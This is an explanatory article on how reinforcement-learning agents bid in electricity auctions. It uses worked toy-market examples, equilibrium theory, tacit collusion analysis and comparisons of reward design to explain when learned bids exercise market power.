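# Reinforcement-learning bidders and market power in electricity markets

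## How electricity auctions set prices and how a generator learns to bid

In many countries, the owners of power stations sell their electricity through auctions. Each owner offers a quantity at a price, and the auctioneer accepts the cheapest offers until they cover demand. Because the same companies bid every day and each round ends in a profit or a loss, the auction suits reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program improves its decisions by trial and error. Researchers have built many simulated markets in which such programs bid on behalf of generators. Some of the programs learn that they earn more by offering electricity above its production cost than at cost. Economists call the ability to profit by raising prices in this way market power, and they were worried about it in electricity markets long before bidding programs existed.

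### The day-ahead auction

Most trading takes place a day before delivery. In the United States, a system operator clears the market, schedules power stations and keeps the grid within its limits. According to the federal energy regulator FERC, the operator forecasts the next day's demand, and power station owners offer to produce in each hour of that day. The operator picks the lowest-cost mix of offers that meets the forecast, and the result is financially binding.

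Electricity auctions select sellers mostly by price. *How Resources Are Selected and Prices Are Set*, a guide by ISO New England, which operates the grid in the north-eastern United States, describes software that accepts offers from lowest to highest price until supply meets demand. The plant that would serve the next increment of demand sets the clearing price, and every accepted seller receives that price, regardless of its own offer. All the competitive wholesale electricity markets in the United States use this rule, called uniform pricing.

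An example with three imaginary generators shows the arithmetic. A generator's marginal cost is the cost of producing one more megawatt-hour (MWh), excluding the cost of building the plant.

| Generator | Capacity | Marginal cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 MW | €20/MWh |
| B | 60 MW | €30/MWh |
| C | 60 MW | €50/MWh |

Demand is 150 MW in every hour, whatever the price. Each generator bids one price, in whole euros, for its entire capacity. No bid may exceed €115, and generators that bid the same price split the remaining demand in proportion to their capacity.

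Suppose all three make truthful bids, that is, offers to sell at marginal cost. The operator takes A's 100 MW and 50 of B's 60 MW to meet demand. B would supply the next megawatt-hour at €30, so A and B both receive €30 per MWh. The operator dispatches the plants, which means it tells A to run at full capacity, B to run at 50 MW and C to stay off. A earns €10 above its marginal cost on each of 100 MWh, or €1,000 an hour. B just covers its marginal cost.

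A second, real-time market corrects for forecast errors. In ISO New England's example, a plant sells 100 MW a day ahead at $52 and collects $5,200. If demand is higher than forecast and the plant supplies another 50 MW at a real-time price of $55, it collects a further $2,750. If its 100 MW isn't needed and the real-time price is $49, the plant buys it back for $4,900 and keeps $300. Only deviations from the day-ahead sale trade at the real-time price, which is why most research on bidding concentrates on the day-ahead market.

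Europe runs the same kind of auction across borders. A single algorithm, EUPHEMIA, takes orders from the power exchanges and line limits from the grid operators, and returns prices, trades and flows between areas, according to *What is Single Day-Ahead Coupling?* by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. The *EUPHEMIA Public Description* (2024), published by the algorithm's owners, PCR PXs, defines its goal as maximizing total surplus, which is the sum of buyers' gains, sellers' gains and revenue from congested lines. When demand is fixed and offers are simple, this means choosing the cheapest offers. Since October 2025, the European auction has priced quarter-hours instead of hours. The exchange BSP SouthPool gives its members the final results at 12:57 on the day before delivery.

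A full power line breaks the single price. When cheap plants sit at one end of a line that can carry no more, the operator has to run dearer plants at the other end, and the price there rises. FERC lists three parts in the locational marginal price, the price at one point of the grid: the cost of the next unit of energy, the energy lost on the way, and congestion. New England has 900 such points, while some other regions apply one price to a whole zone. Pan, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *PowerMarketJax*, a set of simulated power markets for training bidding programs, leave out losses and calculate the price at point n as

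LMPₙ = λ − Σₗ (μₗ⁺ − μₗ⁻) × PTDFₗₙ

Here λ is the energy price common to the whole grid. The two μ terms give the saving if line l could carry one more megawatt in one direction or the other, and both are zero unless the line is full. PTDFₗₙ is the share of an extra megawatt fed in at point n that flows over line l. Power fed in where it adds to the load on a full line is worth less, and the formula lowers the price there accordingly. (A further term matters only in an extreme shortage, when the operator has cut off all the demand at a point.)

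Suppose A's plant is at the far end of a line that can carry at most 80 MW, and B, C and all the customers are at the near end. With truthful bids, A now sends 80 MW, B supplies 60 and C the last 10. Customers pay €50, but one more megawatt-hour at A's end would cost only €20, so A receives €20 and makes no profit. Hogan (2025) treats the difference between two locational prices as the price of transmission between the two points, which is €30 here. From here on, there is no line limit and only one price.

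### What a bid above cost can earn

ISO New England argues that uniform pricing gives sellers a reason to offer at their true cost, since a seller that asks too much may not run and would then earn nothing. This is right for a small seller, because its bid rarely sets the price and a higher bid can only lose it sales. But A is not a small seller. If B and C keep bidding their true costs, A's hourly profit depends on its bid as follows.

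| A's bid (€/MWh) | A's sales (MW) | Clearing price (€/MWh) | A's profit (€/hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 29 | 100 | 30 | 1,000 |
| 30 | 93.75 | 30 | 937.50 |
| 31 | 90 | 31 | 990 |
| 49 | 90 | 49 | 2,610 |
| 50 | 56.25 | 50 | 1,687.50 |
| 51 | 30 | 51 | 930 |
| 107 | 30 | 107 | 2,610 |
| 115 | 30 | 115 | 2,850 |

If A bids €49, it falls behind B in the stack and sells 10 MW less, but it now sets the price, just below C's bid. At €50 it ties with C and has to share sales. At €51 it comes last and sells only the 30 MW that B and C together cannot supply. Each further euro on the bid then adds €30 to A's profit, which exceeds the profit at €49 once the bid reaches €108 and is highest when A bids the price cap.

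A markup is the amount by which a bid or market price exceeds its truthful level. A's bid of €49 has a markup of €29, making it 2.45 times A's cost, while the market price has a markup of €19 because the truthful price was €30. A is also a pivotal supplier, meaning that the market cannot meet demand without its capacity, since B and C together have 120 MW and demand is 150 MW. Withholding means leaving capacity idle that could run at a profit at the market price, as A does with 70 MW when it bids €115. An owner can withhold physically, by not offering the capacity, or economically, as A does here, by pricing it too high for the operator to accept.

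Market power is the ability to raise the price profitably above the competitive level, and a seller can have it without being pivotal. If demand fell to 110 MW, B and C could cover it without A, so A would not be pivotal and would sell nothing if it bid €115. But if A bid €49, it would still sell 50 MW and earn €1,450, compared with €1,000 if it bid truthfully.

Economists measure all this in several ways. With P for the actual price and P* for the price under truthful bids, the price markup is

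markup = P − P*, or as a ratio (P − P*) / P*

so A's bid of €49 raises the price by 63% and its bid of €115 by 283%. The Lerner index sets the gap between price and marginal cost against the price:

L = (P − MC) / P

The Lerner index runs from 0, where price equals marginal cost, towards 1. When A bids €49 and sets the price, its index is 29/49, or 0.59, and at €115 it is 0.83. The formula should use the marginal cost of the plant that sets the price. When every generator bids its true cost, B sets the price at €30 and the index is 0. Using A's cost instead would give 0.33, even though nobody has bid above cost, because A's plant is cheaper to run than B's.

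The Herfindahl–Hirschman index looks at the structure of the market instead of its prices. It adds up the squared market shares, in per cent:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly scores 10,000 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. Here A has 45.5% of capacity and B and C have 27.3% each, which gives a score of about 3,550. The index is easy to calculate but not very informative about a particular hour, because it stays at 3,550 whether demand is 110 MW or 150 MW, even though A's options are very different in the two cases.

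In a real market, only a plant's owner knows its exact cost, so everyone else has to estimate it. Monitoring Analytics (2026), the company that monitors competition in PJM, a large market in the eastern United States, attributed $6.02 of a real-time price of $72.54, about 8%, to positive markup. The accuracy of that figure depends on the cost estimates used. In a simulation, the researcher sets the costs and can rerun the same day with truthful bids to see how the learned bids changed the results.

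### The learning loop

In reinforcement learning, the program that makes decisions is called the agent, and its rule for choosing an action based on what it observes is called the policy. For a generator, each auction is one round of learning, in which the agent observes, bids, receives a reward after the market clears, and adjusts its policy.

The agent bids with limited information. In Pan and colleagues' day-ahead market, each generator's agent observes the public demand forecast and the state of its own plant (whether it is on or off, how long it must stay that way, and its current output), but not its rivals' costs or their bids for the coming day. ASSUME, a simulation framework for electricity markets, also provides price forecasts and past prices, along with the plant's own output and marginal cost.

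The simulation then converts the agent's action into a bid. Pan and colleagues' agents choose one multiple of their truthful offer, never below 1, so A's bid of €49 would be an action of 2.45. In ASSUME's tutorial, the agent's neural network outputs a number between −1 and 1, which the program multiplies by the maximum bid price. With A's cap of €115, an output of 0.43 gives a bid of about €49.

Both are simpler than real bids. A real generator usually offers successive blocks of output at rising prices, between a price floor and a cap. Real caps are far above A's: ERCOT (2025), the Texas system operator, lists a day-ahead offer cap of $5,000, and the common European maximum stood at €4,000 in September 2022. *A Dual-Positive Monotone Parameterization for Multi-Segment Bids and a Validity Assessment Framework* (Xu, Jing and Pan, 2026) sorted twelve earlier studies by how they modelled bids.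 The agent shifted or scaled a whole curve in seven, named a single price for a fixed quantity in two, and used separate price steps in only three. One of the twelve met every requirement of a real bid. The format can matter even in the toy market. If A could offer 89 MW at cost and the other 11 MW at the cap, C would supply the last megawatt and set the price at €50. A would then earn €2,670, slightly more than its €49 bid brings.

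Stepped bids also create a technical problem, because a network's raw output may put the prices in the wrong order or above the cap. Programmers commonly fix this by sorting or clipping the prices, but Xu and colleagues show that the learning signal can then stop matching the bid submitted to the market, so training appears to converge when it has not found a good strategy. Their method builds the stepped bid from positive increments, which makes every output valid. With a single learner, where they could calculate the maximum possible profit, the method came within about 3% of it.

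The reward, in the plainest version, is profit:

reward = MWh sold × (clearing price − marginal cost)

The true cost appears only in this formula. The operator clears the market on the bids and never learns it. A euro from a higher price therefore counts for exactly as much as a euro from cheaper fuel, and nothing in the loop tells the agent that one of them is market power. (Designers can choose other rewards, and the learned bid changes when they do.)

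An agent that always repeated its best bid so far would never learn what other bids would earn, so it has to explore. One common rule, ε-greedy, takes a random action with a small probability ε and the best-known action the rest of the time. ASSUME instead adds random noise to the bid. Its tutorial recommends centring the first experiments on the plant's marginal cost, which is sensible but means that the agent tries many more bids near the truthful one than near the cap early in training.

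### Q-learning and actor-critic methods

Q-learning keeps a table with one entry for each combination of situation and action. The entry estimates the total reward that follows from taking that action in that situation. After each auction the program moves the entry part of the way towards what it has just experienced:

Q(s, b) ← Q(s, b) + β [ r + γ max Q(s′, b′) − Q(s, b) ]

where s is the situation, b the bid, r the reward, s′ the next situation and b′ any bid available there. The learning rate β sets how far the entry moves. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the next period's reward counts relative to the present one. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Applications of Reinforcement Learning in Deregulated Power Market*, point out the method's main limit, which is that the table grows exponentially as situations and actions gain dimensions.

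Every hour is the same, so A's table covers one situation and has 96 entries, one for each whole-euro bid from its cost up to the cap. Today's bid does not affect tomorrow, so γ does not change which bid is best and can be zero. Suppose β is one half and every entry starts at zero. A bids €20 and earns €1,000, which raises the entry for €20 to 500. Without exploration, A would keep bidding €20, because 500 beats all the zeros. Eventually, however, A tries €49 at random and earns €2,610, which raises that entry to 1,305. Now €49 is the best-known bid, so A repeats it, and the entry climbs towards 2,610.

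Finding €115 takes longer. One trial earns €2,850 but raises the entry for that bid only to 1,425, so A goes back to €49. The entry needs four trials to reach about 2,672 and exceed the entry for €49. If A explores one time in ten and picks at random among the 96 bids, it tries €115 once in 960 rounds on average, so four trials take about 3,840 rounds, or 160 days of hourly auctions. This delay is a good reason to train in a simulator. Pan and colleagues' software runs more than 27,000 rounds a second, even with 1,200 participants in each market.

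Actor-critic methods replace the table with two neural networks. The actor turns observations into a bid that can take any value in a range, and the critic estimates how much reward that bid will bring. The critic learns from past auctions, and the actor then shifts its bid slightly in the direction that raises the critic's estimate. Zhu and colleagues found that one of these methods, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), was the state of the art in bidding research in 2022. PPO and SAC are also widely used. Xu and colleagues recommend actor-critic methods for realistic bids because steps in price and quantity are continuous, and a table would have to divide them into an enormous number of combinations.

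Small steps can also keep an actor from finding the best bid, as A's profits show. Between €31 and €49, each extra euro in the bid adds €90 an hour to profit. An actor that starts near cost can follow this rise once its noise has carried it past the flat stretch below €30. Profit drops sharply at €50, so an actor that moves only a little at a time will probably settle just below that. An actor that started at €60, where profit again rises with the bid, would move all the way up to the cap. Two identical programs could therefore learn very different bids in the same market, and only one of them would have found the best bid.

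Learners have found a more profitable, higher bid in some simulations but not in others. ASSUME's tutorial trains an agent to bid for one large plant with a marginal cost of €55.7, where the next plant costs €85.7. The agent's reward is its profit minus a penalty for missed profit. Once trained, it almost never bids its own cost, and its bids cluster just below €85.7, the counterpart of A's €49. Pan and colleagues simulated a market for local grid support with pay-as-bid rules, under which each accepted seller receives its own bid. All four types of learner stayed near the price floor. In some configurations, a single seller could have earned more by asking over three times as much, but any small increase lost it money.

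### Several learners at once

So far B and C have kept their bids fixed. If they learn too, A's table goes out of date while A is filling it in. Suppose A has settled on bidding €115. B and C would sell all their capacity at any bid below that, and their bids have drifted up to €60 and €70. A bid of €49 would now sell all of A's 100 MW at B's price of €60 and earn €4,000, but A's table still lists 2,610 for that bid. Each generator's best bid depends on what the others have learned, and the learning process may settle on more than one set of bids.

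The simplest response is to ignore the problem and use independent learning, in which each agent trains on its own observations and reward and treats its rivals as part of the environment. Pan and colleagues' agents learn this way, with no shared critic and no communication. This approach is also the closest to what a company could do with its own records.

In centralised training, the critic sees the observations and actions of all the agents, so it can attribute a change in one agent's profit to another's new bid instead of treating it as chance. Each actor still bids using only its own observations, and the critic is not used after training. ASSUME trains its agents this way, with two critics per agent to reduce the tendency to overestimate an action's value. *Learning Stability of Replay-Based Co-Optimization for Transmission Expansion under Strategic Bidding* (2026) applies the multi-agent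 form of DDPG, which is built on the same principle, to a day-ahead market with limited transmission lines.

The extra information makes learning more stable, but competitors in a real market do not have it. Zhu and colleagues call this an obstacle to practical use, because bids and costs are confidential. They describe variants in which each agent estimates its rivals' policies from its own observations. A central critic is a legitimate shortcut for a researcher who wants to know where bids might settle, but it is weaker evidence about whether separate companies, each learning only from its own results, would settle on the same bids.

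## What economic theory predicts about bids above cost

Economists can often work out which bids are profitable in an auction without simulating any learning. They usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of bids from which no single bidder can gain by changing its own bid. If the learners' bids stop changing, a Nash equilibrium is the natural outcome to expect, since at any other set of bids at least one bidder could still gain by changing its bid.

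### Small sellers and large ones

A seller too small to affect the price can do no better than to bid its marginal cost. If that cost is €30, bidding €40 instead changes its profit only when the price is between €30 and €40, because it then misses a profitable sale. Bidding €25 changes its profit only when the price is between €25 and €30, because it then produces at a loss. The seller can bid its marginal cost without forecasting the price or knowing anything about its rivals.

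The argument only works if the seller's income depends on the market price and not on its own bid. Under pay-as-bid, even a tiny seller would bid above cost, because a truthful bid earns no profit. Some uniform-price markets have a similar problem. Operators occasionally run a plant when the price is below its offer, so that it can reach the output they want later, and then cover the shortfall with a separate payment based on the offer. In *Ramping Procurement and Bid-Cost Recovery in Real-Time Market*, Chen, Norambuena and Tong (2026) point out that such payments encourage strategic bidding. They propose a higher uniform price that makes the payments unnecessary, and show that it restores the incentive to bid truthfully for sellers that assume their bids don't affect the price.

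A large seller has to weigh a higher price against lost sales. Let D(p) be its residual demand, the demand left at price p after its rivals have sold what they offer at that price. With a constant marginal cost c, its profit is

profit = (p − c) × D(p)

Raising the price by one euro brings in an extra euro on each of the D(p) megawatt-hours that it still sells. It also loses |D′(p)| megawatt-hours of sales, each of which would have earned p − c. At the best price the gain and the loss are equal:

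p − c = D(p) / |D′(p)|

The left-hand side is the markup. On the right, D(p) is the quantity on which the bidder earns a higher price, and |D′(p)| measures how quickly sales fall as the price rises, because customers buy less or rivals offer more. Dividing both sides by p turns the markup into the Lerner index, which equals 1 divided by the elasticity of residual demand (the percentage of sales lost for each 1% rise in price). *The supply function equilibrium and its policy implications for wholesale electricity auctions* (Holmberg and Newbery, 2010) uses the condition in that form.

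Suppose a seller's marginal cost is €20 and it would sell 80 MW at that price. If it loses 1 MW of sales for every euro it adds to the price, its most profitable price is €60. If it loses 4 MW per euro, that price is €30, and if it loses 40 MW per euro, it is €21, a markup of only €1. In the limiting case of the small seller, any price increase loses all its sales, so the best markup is zero.

In the earlier example, generator A's residual demand drops from 90 MW to 30 MW at C's bid of €50. Elsewhere |D′(p)| is zero, so A can raise its price without selling less. Its candidate bids were therefore €49, just below the step, and the cap of €115.

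Forward contracts, in which a generator sells output in advance at a fixed price, weaken the incentive to bid above cost. The generator earns nothing extra from a higher auction price on output it has already sold, so Holmberg and Newbery subtract the contracted quantity from D(p). If A had sold 90 of its 100 MW forward, a bid of €49 would leave it no uncontracted sales to profit from. A bid of €115 would be very costly, because A would produce only 30 MW and have to buy the other 60 at €115 to honour its contracts. A would do best to bid at cost. Holmberg and Newbery put contract cover in most real markets at 80–100%, so a simulation without contracts probably exaggerates what a real generator would gain from a high bid.

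### Supply-function equilibrium

The markup condition takes rivals' offers as given, but the rivals are solving the same problem. Klemperer and Meyer (1989), in *Supply Function Equilibria in Oligopoly under Uncertainty*, let each firm choose a supply function, a whole curve relating the quantity it sells to the price. In a supply-function equilibrium, each firm's curve is the best response to the other firms' curves. For a firm that sells q, the markup condition becomes

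p − c = q / (b + Σ Sⱼ′(p))

where c is the marginal cost at output q, b is the amount by which customers cut their demand per euro, and the sum adds up the extra output that rivals offer per euro. Electricity customers hardly react to the hourly price, so b is small and nearly all the restraint comes from rivals. High bids therefore reinforce each other. When rivals offer less extra output per euro, a firm's own best markup grows.

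In a simple model, offers rise further above cost when fewer firms compete. Suppose n identical firms each have a marginal cost that rises linearly with output, demand does not respond to price, and no firm reaches its capacity limit. In one equilibrium, each firm's offer rises (n − 1)/(n − 2) times as fast as its marginal cost, which is twice as fast with three firms and 1.125 times as fast with ten.

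Klemperer and Meyer found an enormous number of equilibria when firms know demand exactly, because only one point on each firm's supply curve then affects profits and the rest can take almost any shape. Uncertain demand makes the whole curve matter and eliminates most of these equilibria. Those that remain lie between Bertrand competition, where firms compete on price and push it down to cost, and Cournot competition, where firms fix quantities and the price stays high. According to Holmberg and Newbery, a single equilibrium remains if there is even a tiny chance that demand will exhaust the capacity of all firms but one. When demand does not respond to price, the price in that equilibrium is close to marginal cost when capacity is plentiful and close to the price cap when it is scarce.

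They also cite a 1992 study of England and Wales, which estimated the average welfare loss from strategic bidding at 1.3% of profits with five equal producers and 8.5–9.8% with two. Eschenbaum's *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (2026) still calls the approach the canonical framework for strategic bidding in uniform-price electricity auctions.

### Capacity limits and two equilibria

Generators' real offers consist of steps rather than smooth curves. Von der Fehr and Harbord (1993), in *Spot Market Competition in the UK Electricity Industry*, modelled the British market as a sealed-bid auction for separate units of supply. They predicted volatile prices above marginal cost and inefficient dispatch, with expensive plants running while cheaper ones stand idle.

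Fabra, von der Fehr and Harbord (2004), in *Designing Electricity Auctions*, analyse a similar auction with two sellers and find that the price jumps from cost to the cap when demand passes a threshold. Suppose each seller has 50 MW and no running costs. Below 50 MW of demand, either could serve the whole market, so they undercut each other until the price falls to cost. Above 50 MW, neither can serve the whole market alone, so both are pivotal and the price rises to the cap. One seller bids the cap and serves whatever demand the other cannot, while the other bids low enough that undercutting it would be unprofitable.

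Economists disagree about whether smooth supply curves or stepped ones better describe electricity bids. Fabra and colleagues object that smooth curves allow some high-price equilibria that cannot exist with steps, because slightly undercutting a step always wins a whole block of sales. The stepped model clearly fits better for simulated agents that bid one price per plant.

It also describes the three-generator example, which has two very different equilibria at a demand of 150 MW. B bids €49 in one and A bids €115 in the other, while the other two generators bid truthfully in each case.

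| Per hour | All truthful (not an equilibrium) | B bids €49 | A bids €115 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per MWh | €30 | €49 | €115 |
| A's profit | €1,000 | €2,900 | €2,850 |
| B's profit | €0 | €950 | €5,100 |
| C's profit | €0 | €0 | €3,900 |
| Customers' payments | €4,500 | €7,350 | €17,250 |
| Production cost | €3,500 | €3,500 | €5,400 |

When B bids €49, it cannot raise its bid further without reaching C's €50, and a lower bid would only reduce the price. C would have to sell below cost to win any sales. A sells all its output for a profit of €2,900, compared with €2,850 if it bid the cap.

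When A bids €115, B and C already sell everything they have at the highest possible price. A sells only 30 MW, but it still earns more than the €2,610 it could make at most by bidding below €50 while B and C bid truthfully. A earns slightly less than in the €49 equilibrium, and its rivals get nearly all the benefit of the high price. Production costs rise by €1,900 because C's expensive plant runs while most of A's cheap one stands idle, the inefficient dispatch that von der Fehr and Harbord predicted.

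The €49 equilibrium is fragile. If the cap were €117, A would abandon it, because bidding the cap would earn A €2,910 instead of €2,900. Fabra and colleagues give a three-seller example in which a competitive and a high-price equilibrium also coexist, so the overlap isn't specific to these numbers.

Neither equilibrium involves collusion. A would bid €115 even if the auction were held only once, and the simple Q-learner that found this bid by trial and error gave no weight to future hours. This is unilateral market power, which a seller can use without relying on its rivals' restraint. A high learned price is therefore not enough to show collusion, and in this market no price would be, because a one-shot equilibrium already reaches the cap.

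The word "competitive" can be confusing here. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024), a paper on pricing algorithms, counts any price up to the highest one-shot Nash price as competitive. By that definition, €115 is competitive even though it is nearly four times the truthful price. The same difficulty arises in real markets. Fabra and colleagues note that Sweeting claimed to have found collusion in England and Wales in the late 1990s and that Newbery challenged the finding.

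### Markets without an equilibrium

A full power line can leave a market with no equilibrium. Tang and Jain (2013) proved this in *A Nash Equilibrium Need Not Exist in the Locational Marginal Pricing Mechanism*, using networks of just two and three points. To illustrate their two-point case with invented numbers, suppose a generator with a marginal cost of €20 sits at one end of a line that can carry 80 MW. At the other end are customers who need 110 MW and a generator with a marginal cost of €50. Either generator could produce the full 110 MW, and the cap is €115.

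The more expensive generator always sells at least 30 MW, because the line cannot bring in enough to replace it. If it sells only 30 MW, it should bid the cap of €115. The cheaper generator then bids €114 and fills the line. The more expensive one can now bid €113 and sell all 110 MW, the cheaper one responds with €112, and so on. Once the cheaper generator is down to €68, the more expensive one would earn more by selling 30 MW at the cap than by cutting its bid again. It goes back to €115 and the cycle restarts.

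The proof covers fixed bids. If bidders choose from a finite list of prices, there is always an equilibrium in which they randomise, but a learner that looks for one best bid may keep changing its bid in response to its rival's indefinitely. An algorithm that fails to converge in such a market is therefore not necessarily faulty.

Tang and Jain also show that there is no upper limit on how wasteful an equilibrium can be. In one of their examples, production costs (k + 1)/2 times the minimum, where k is the ratio of the more expensive generator's marginal cost to the cheaper one's. But they also show that an equilibrium with the cheapest possible dispatch exists if no line is full under truthful bids and no generator is pivotal. The price can still be high with the cheapest dispatch, as it is when B bids €49.

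### Collusion in a repeated auction

In tacit collusion, prices stay high without any agreement because each seller expects its rivals to react if it competes harder. At a demand of 110 MW, the three generators would need something like this to keep the price at €115. None of them is pivotal, and in a single auction the price would be no higher than €49. It would reach €49, for example, if A bid that amount and the others bid their true costs.

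Suppose that all three bid €115 and share the demand in proportion to capacity. Any one of them could double its profit for an hour by bidding €114, because its rivals would still set the price at €115. It might hold back if it expected everyone to return to the €49 bids for good after that. Write π꜀ for the hourly profit from going along, π_d for the profit in the hour of undercutting, π_p for the profit afterwards, and γ for the discount factor. Going along is at least as profitable as undercutting if

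π꜀ / (1 − γ) ≥ π_d + γ π_p / (1 − γ)

which means that γ must be at least (π_d − π꜀) / (π_d − π_p).

| | All bid €115 | Hour of undercutting | Every hour afterwards | Lowest γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €4,750 | €9,500 | €1,450 | 0.59 |
| B | €2,550 | €5,100 | €1,140 | 0.64 |
| C | €1,950 | €3,900 | €0 | 0.50 |

B needs the most patience, so a price of €115 can last if γ is at least 0.64 for everyone. Real companies easily meet this condition because a profit an hour from now is worth practically as much to them as a profit now. In a simulation, the programmer chooses γ, and if it is zero, the prospect of punishment has no effect on bids. The threat is also credible, because the bids that follow an undercut are themselves a Nash equilibrium, so nobody gains by abandoning the punishment.

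This shows how collusion could last once it existed, but not how it would begin. Patient generators could equally well bid for a price of €49 every hour, or for many prices in between, and they would have to settle on the same one without discussing it. Researchers who suspect trained agents of collusion therefore check both the price and how the agents react when a rival undercuts them.

Rivals must also notice an undercut before they can punish it. If A undercuts in the example, the price stays at €115, but B and C each see their sales fall from 30 MW to 5 MW. The two firms in Fabra (2003), *Tacit Collusion in Repeated Auctions*, also see only the market price and their own sales, which is enough to support collusion. A real generator would be less sure why its sales had fallen, because demand fluctuates and plants break down. Heidhues and Blume (2008), in *Modeling Tacit Collusion in Auctions*,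 study bidders who see who won past auctions but not what they bid. Without communication, this limited information makes collusion less profitable for impatient bidders, but sufficiently patient ones can largely overcome the problem.

Fabra found that uniform pricing makes collusion easier than pay-as-bid pricing does. Suppose that two plants have 40 MW each and no running costs, and that customers buy 100 MW minus 1 MW for every euro of the price. The plants' joint profit is highest at €50, where customers buy 50 MW.

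Under pay-as-bid, both plants have to bid €50 to be paid €50. Each earns €1,250, and either could earn almost €2,000 by bidding slightly less. Under uniform pricing, only one plant has to bid €50. The other can bid €20, sell all its output at €50 and earn €2,000, so it has no reason to deviate. The high bidder sells just 10 MW and earns €500. Its best deviation is to bid €30 and earn €900, which is more than it would earn by undercutting the €20 bid. But if the plants swap roles every round, the high bidder can expect €2,000 in the next one. The harshest credible punishment leaves each plant with €900 a round under both rules. Collusion at €50 then requires a discount factor of at least 0.68 under pay-as-bid, but only 0.36 under uniform pricing.

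*Tacit collusion and capacity withholding in repeated uniform price auctions* extends the comparison to several identical firms that choose a quantity as well as a price. For some discount factors, these firms can sustain the monopoly outcome under uniform pricing but not under pay-as-bid, though they may have to withhold capacity. Fabra adds that collusion is harder to detect under uniform pricing, because one high bid and one low bid can also be an equilibrium of an auction held only once, whereas identical pay-as-bid offers look suspicious.

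Her model assumes that customers buy less when the price rises. When demand is fixed, sellers in a uniform-price auction can often reach the monopoly price in a single round, as A does at 150 MW, so they don't need to collude.

### What no-regret learning guarantees

Another branch of theory starts from the learning algorithm. A bidder's regret is the extra profit that it would have earned by submitting the best single bid in every round, given what its rivals actually bid. After T rounds it is

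R(T) = max over b of Σ u(b, rivals' bids in round t) − Σ u(own bid in round t, rivals' bids in round t)

where u is the profit in one round and b is any fixed bid. A no-regret algorithm makes the average, R(T)/T, shrink to zero over time. Abate, Majdi and colleagues, in *Learning to Bid in Forward Electricity Markets Using a No-Regret Algorithm*, point out that European exchanges publish the combined supply and demand curves after each auction, so a bidder can calculate what its other bids would have earned. (A regret term in a reward function is something else. It counts the profit that a generator missed at the price that actually occurred, while R(T) also allows for the effect of a different bid on the price.)

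If all bidders use no-regret algorithms, their record of bids approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a probability distribution over combinations of bids in which no bidder could raise its average profit by committing in advance to one fixed bid. The requirement is so weak that, as *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes, such an equilibrium can include dominated bids, which are worse than some alternative whatever the rivals do.

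A small example shows how prices can stay high. Two sellers with no costs compete for one customer, who buys from the cheaper seller or splits the purchase if they tie. They can ask any whole number of euros from 1 to 10, and no pair of fixed prices above €2 is a Nash equilibrium. Suppose both sellers always ask the same price, but that price varies. It is never below €3, and the chance that it is at least p is 3/p for any whole number p from 3 to 10. The average price is then about €6.29, and each seller earns half of that on average, or €3.14. A seller that switched to a fixed price p would make the sale with probability at most 3/p, so it would earn at most €3 on average. Neither seller therefore has any regret about not choosing a fixed price, although the average price is more than three times the highest fixed equilibrium price.

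Maiti, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Bertrand Paradox via Equilibrium Analysis of No-regret Learners*, prove that two sellers using no-regret algorithms can sustain high prices for any demand curve that does not rise with price. In their calculations, each seller could earn up to about 37% of a monopolist's profit, but the possible gains became negligible with more than five firms. They stress that the theorem shows only that such prices are possible and does not imply that any particular no-regret algorithm will produce them.

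In their model, prices fall to cost if both sellers meet a stricter standard, called no swap regret. To meet it, a seller must also have nothing to gain from replacing one of its bids with another every time it makes that bid. The sellers in the example fail this test, because either could win the whole sale instead of half by asking €9 whenever it would have asked €10. If only one seller meets the stricter standard, high prices are possible again. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* shows that prices can also get close to the monopoly level when one seller uses a no-regret algorithm and the other maximises its own profit against it, even if the second seller never reacts to what the first one does.

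Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, ran two standard no-regret algorithms in a market with two sellers, and both settled on the Nash price. They proved that other no-regret algorithms could reach arbitrarily high prices in a version of that market where customers had to buy. They also identified a broad class of learners that cannot collude there because they stop using a price once another price has almost always done better. Q-learning is outside this class when it gives weight to future rewards, because it may accept a lower profit now to avoid a price war later. Remembering past prices does not by itself put a learner outside the class.

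In Nisan and Zerah's market, these learners reach the Nash price, which is not the same as marginal cost. Nisan and Zerah also prove a more general theorem for any game with a finite set of actions, but it shows only that such learners give up actions that repeated elimination of dominated actions would remove. Bids that form a Nash equilibrium always survive this elimination, so a learner in the safe class could still lead A to bid €115.

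## How the choice of reward changes the learned bid

A learning agent tries to maximize whatever reward its programmer chooses, which need not be profit. Suppose again that demand is 150 MW, the cap is €115, and B and C bid their true costs. The table scores three of A's possible bids under five rewards.

| Reward per hour | A bids €20 | A bids €49 | A bids €115 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | 1,000 | 2,610 | 2,850 |
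| Profit minus A's profit from a truthful bid | 0 | 1,610 | 1,850 |
| Profit minus 10% of the profit A missed (a regret term) | 1,000 | 2,581 | 2,185 |
| Profit minus €10 for each euro of A's markup | 1,000 | 2,320 | 1,900 |
| Profit plus 10% of B's and C's profits | 1,000 | 2,724 | 3,750 |

In each row, the best of these three bids is also the best of all 96 that A can make. The market is the same in every row, but the best bid is €49 with the regret term or the markup penalty and €115 with the other three rewards.

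### Profit and its stand-ins

Most researchers reward profit. *PowerZooJax* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a second set of simulated power systems, in which five generating companies bid every half-hour and each company's reward is its sales revenue minus its true production cost.

Some studies reward the agent with a simpler quantity than profit, which can change the best bid. *Exploring market power using deep reinforcement learning for intelligent bidding strategies* (2020) uses the average electricity price, on the grounds that it closely matches profit. That is reasonable if the agent's sales hardly depend on its bid, but A sells less when it bids high. If the cap were €100, A would earn €2,400 by bidding the cap and €2,610 by bidding €49, so its best bid would be €49 if it were rewarded with profit and €100 if it were rewarded with the price. The difference matters because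 the paper aimed to find the point at which market power inflates prices.

*Reinforcement Learning for Bidding Strategy Optimization in Day-Ahead Energy Market* (2024) calculates the reward for each accepted offer from its own offer price instead of the market price. Under uniform pricing, a small seller with a cost of €30 per MWh makes a profit of €30 per MWh when the market price is €60, whether it bids €30 or €59. With this reward, it would get nothing for the first bid and €29 for the second. The agent would learn to bid just below the price it expects, even if it had no influence on that price, so its markup would not be evidence of market power.

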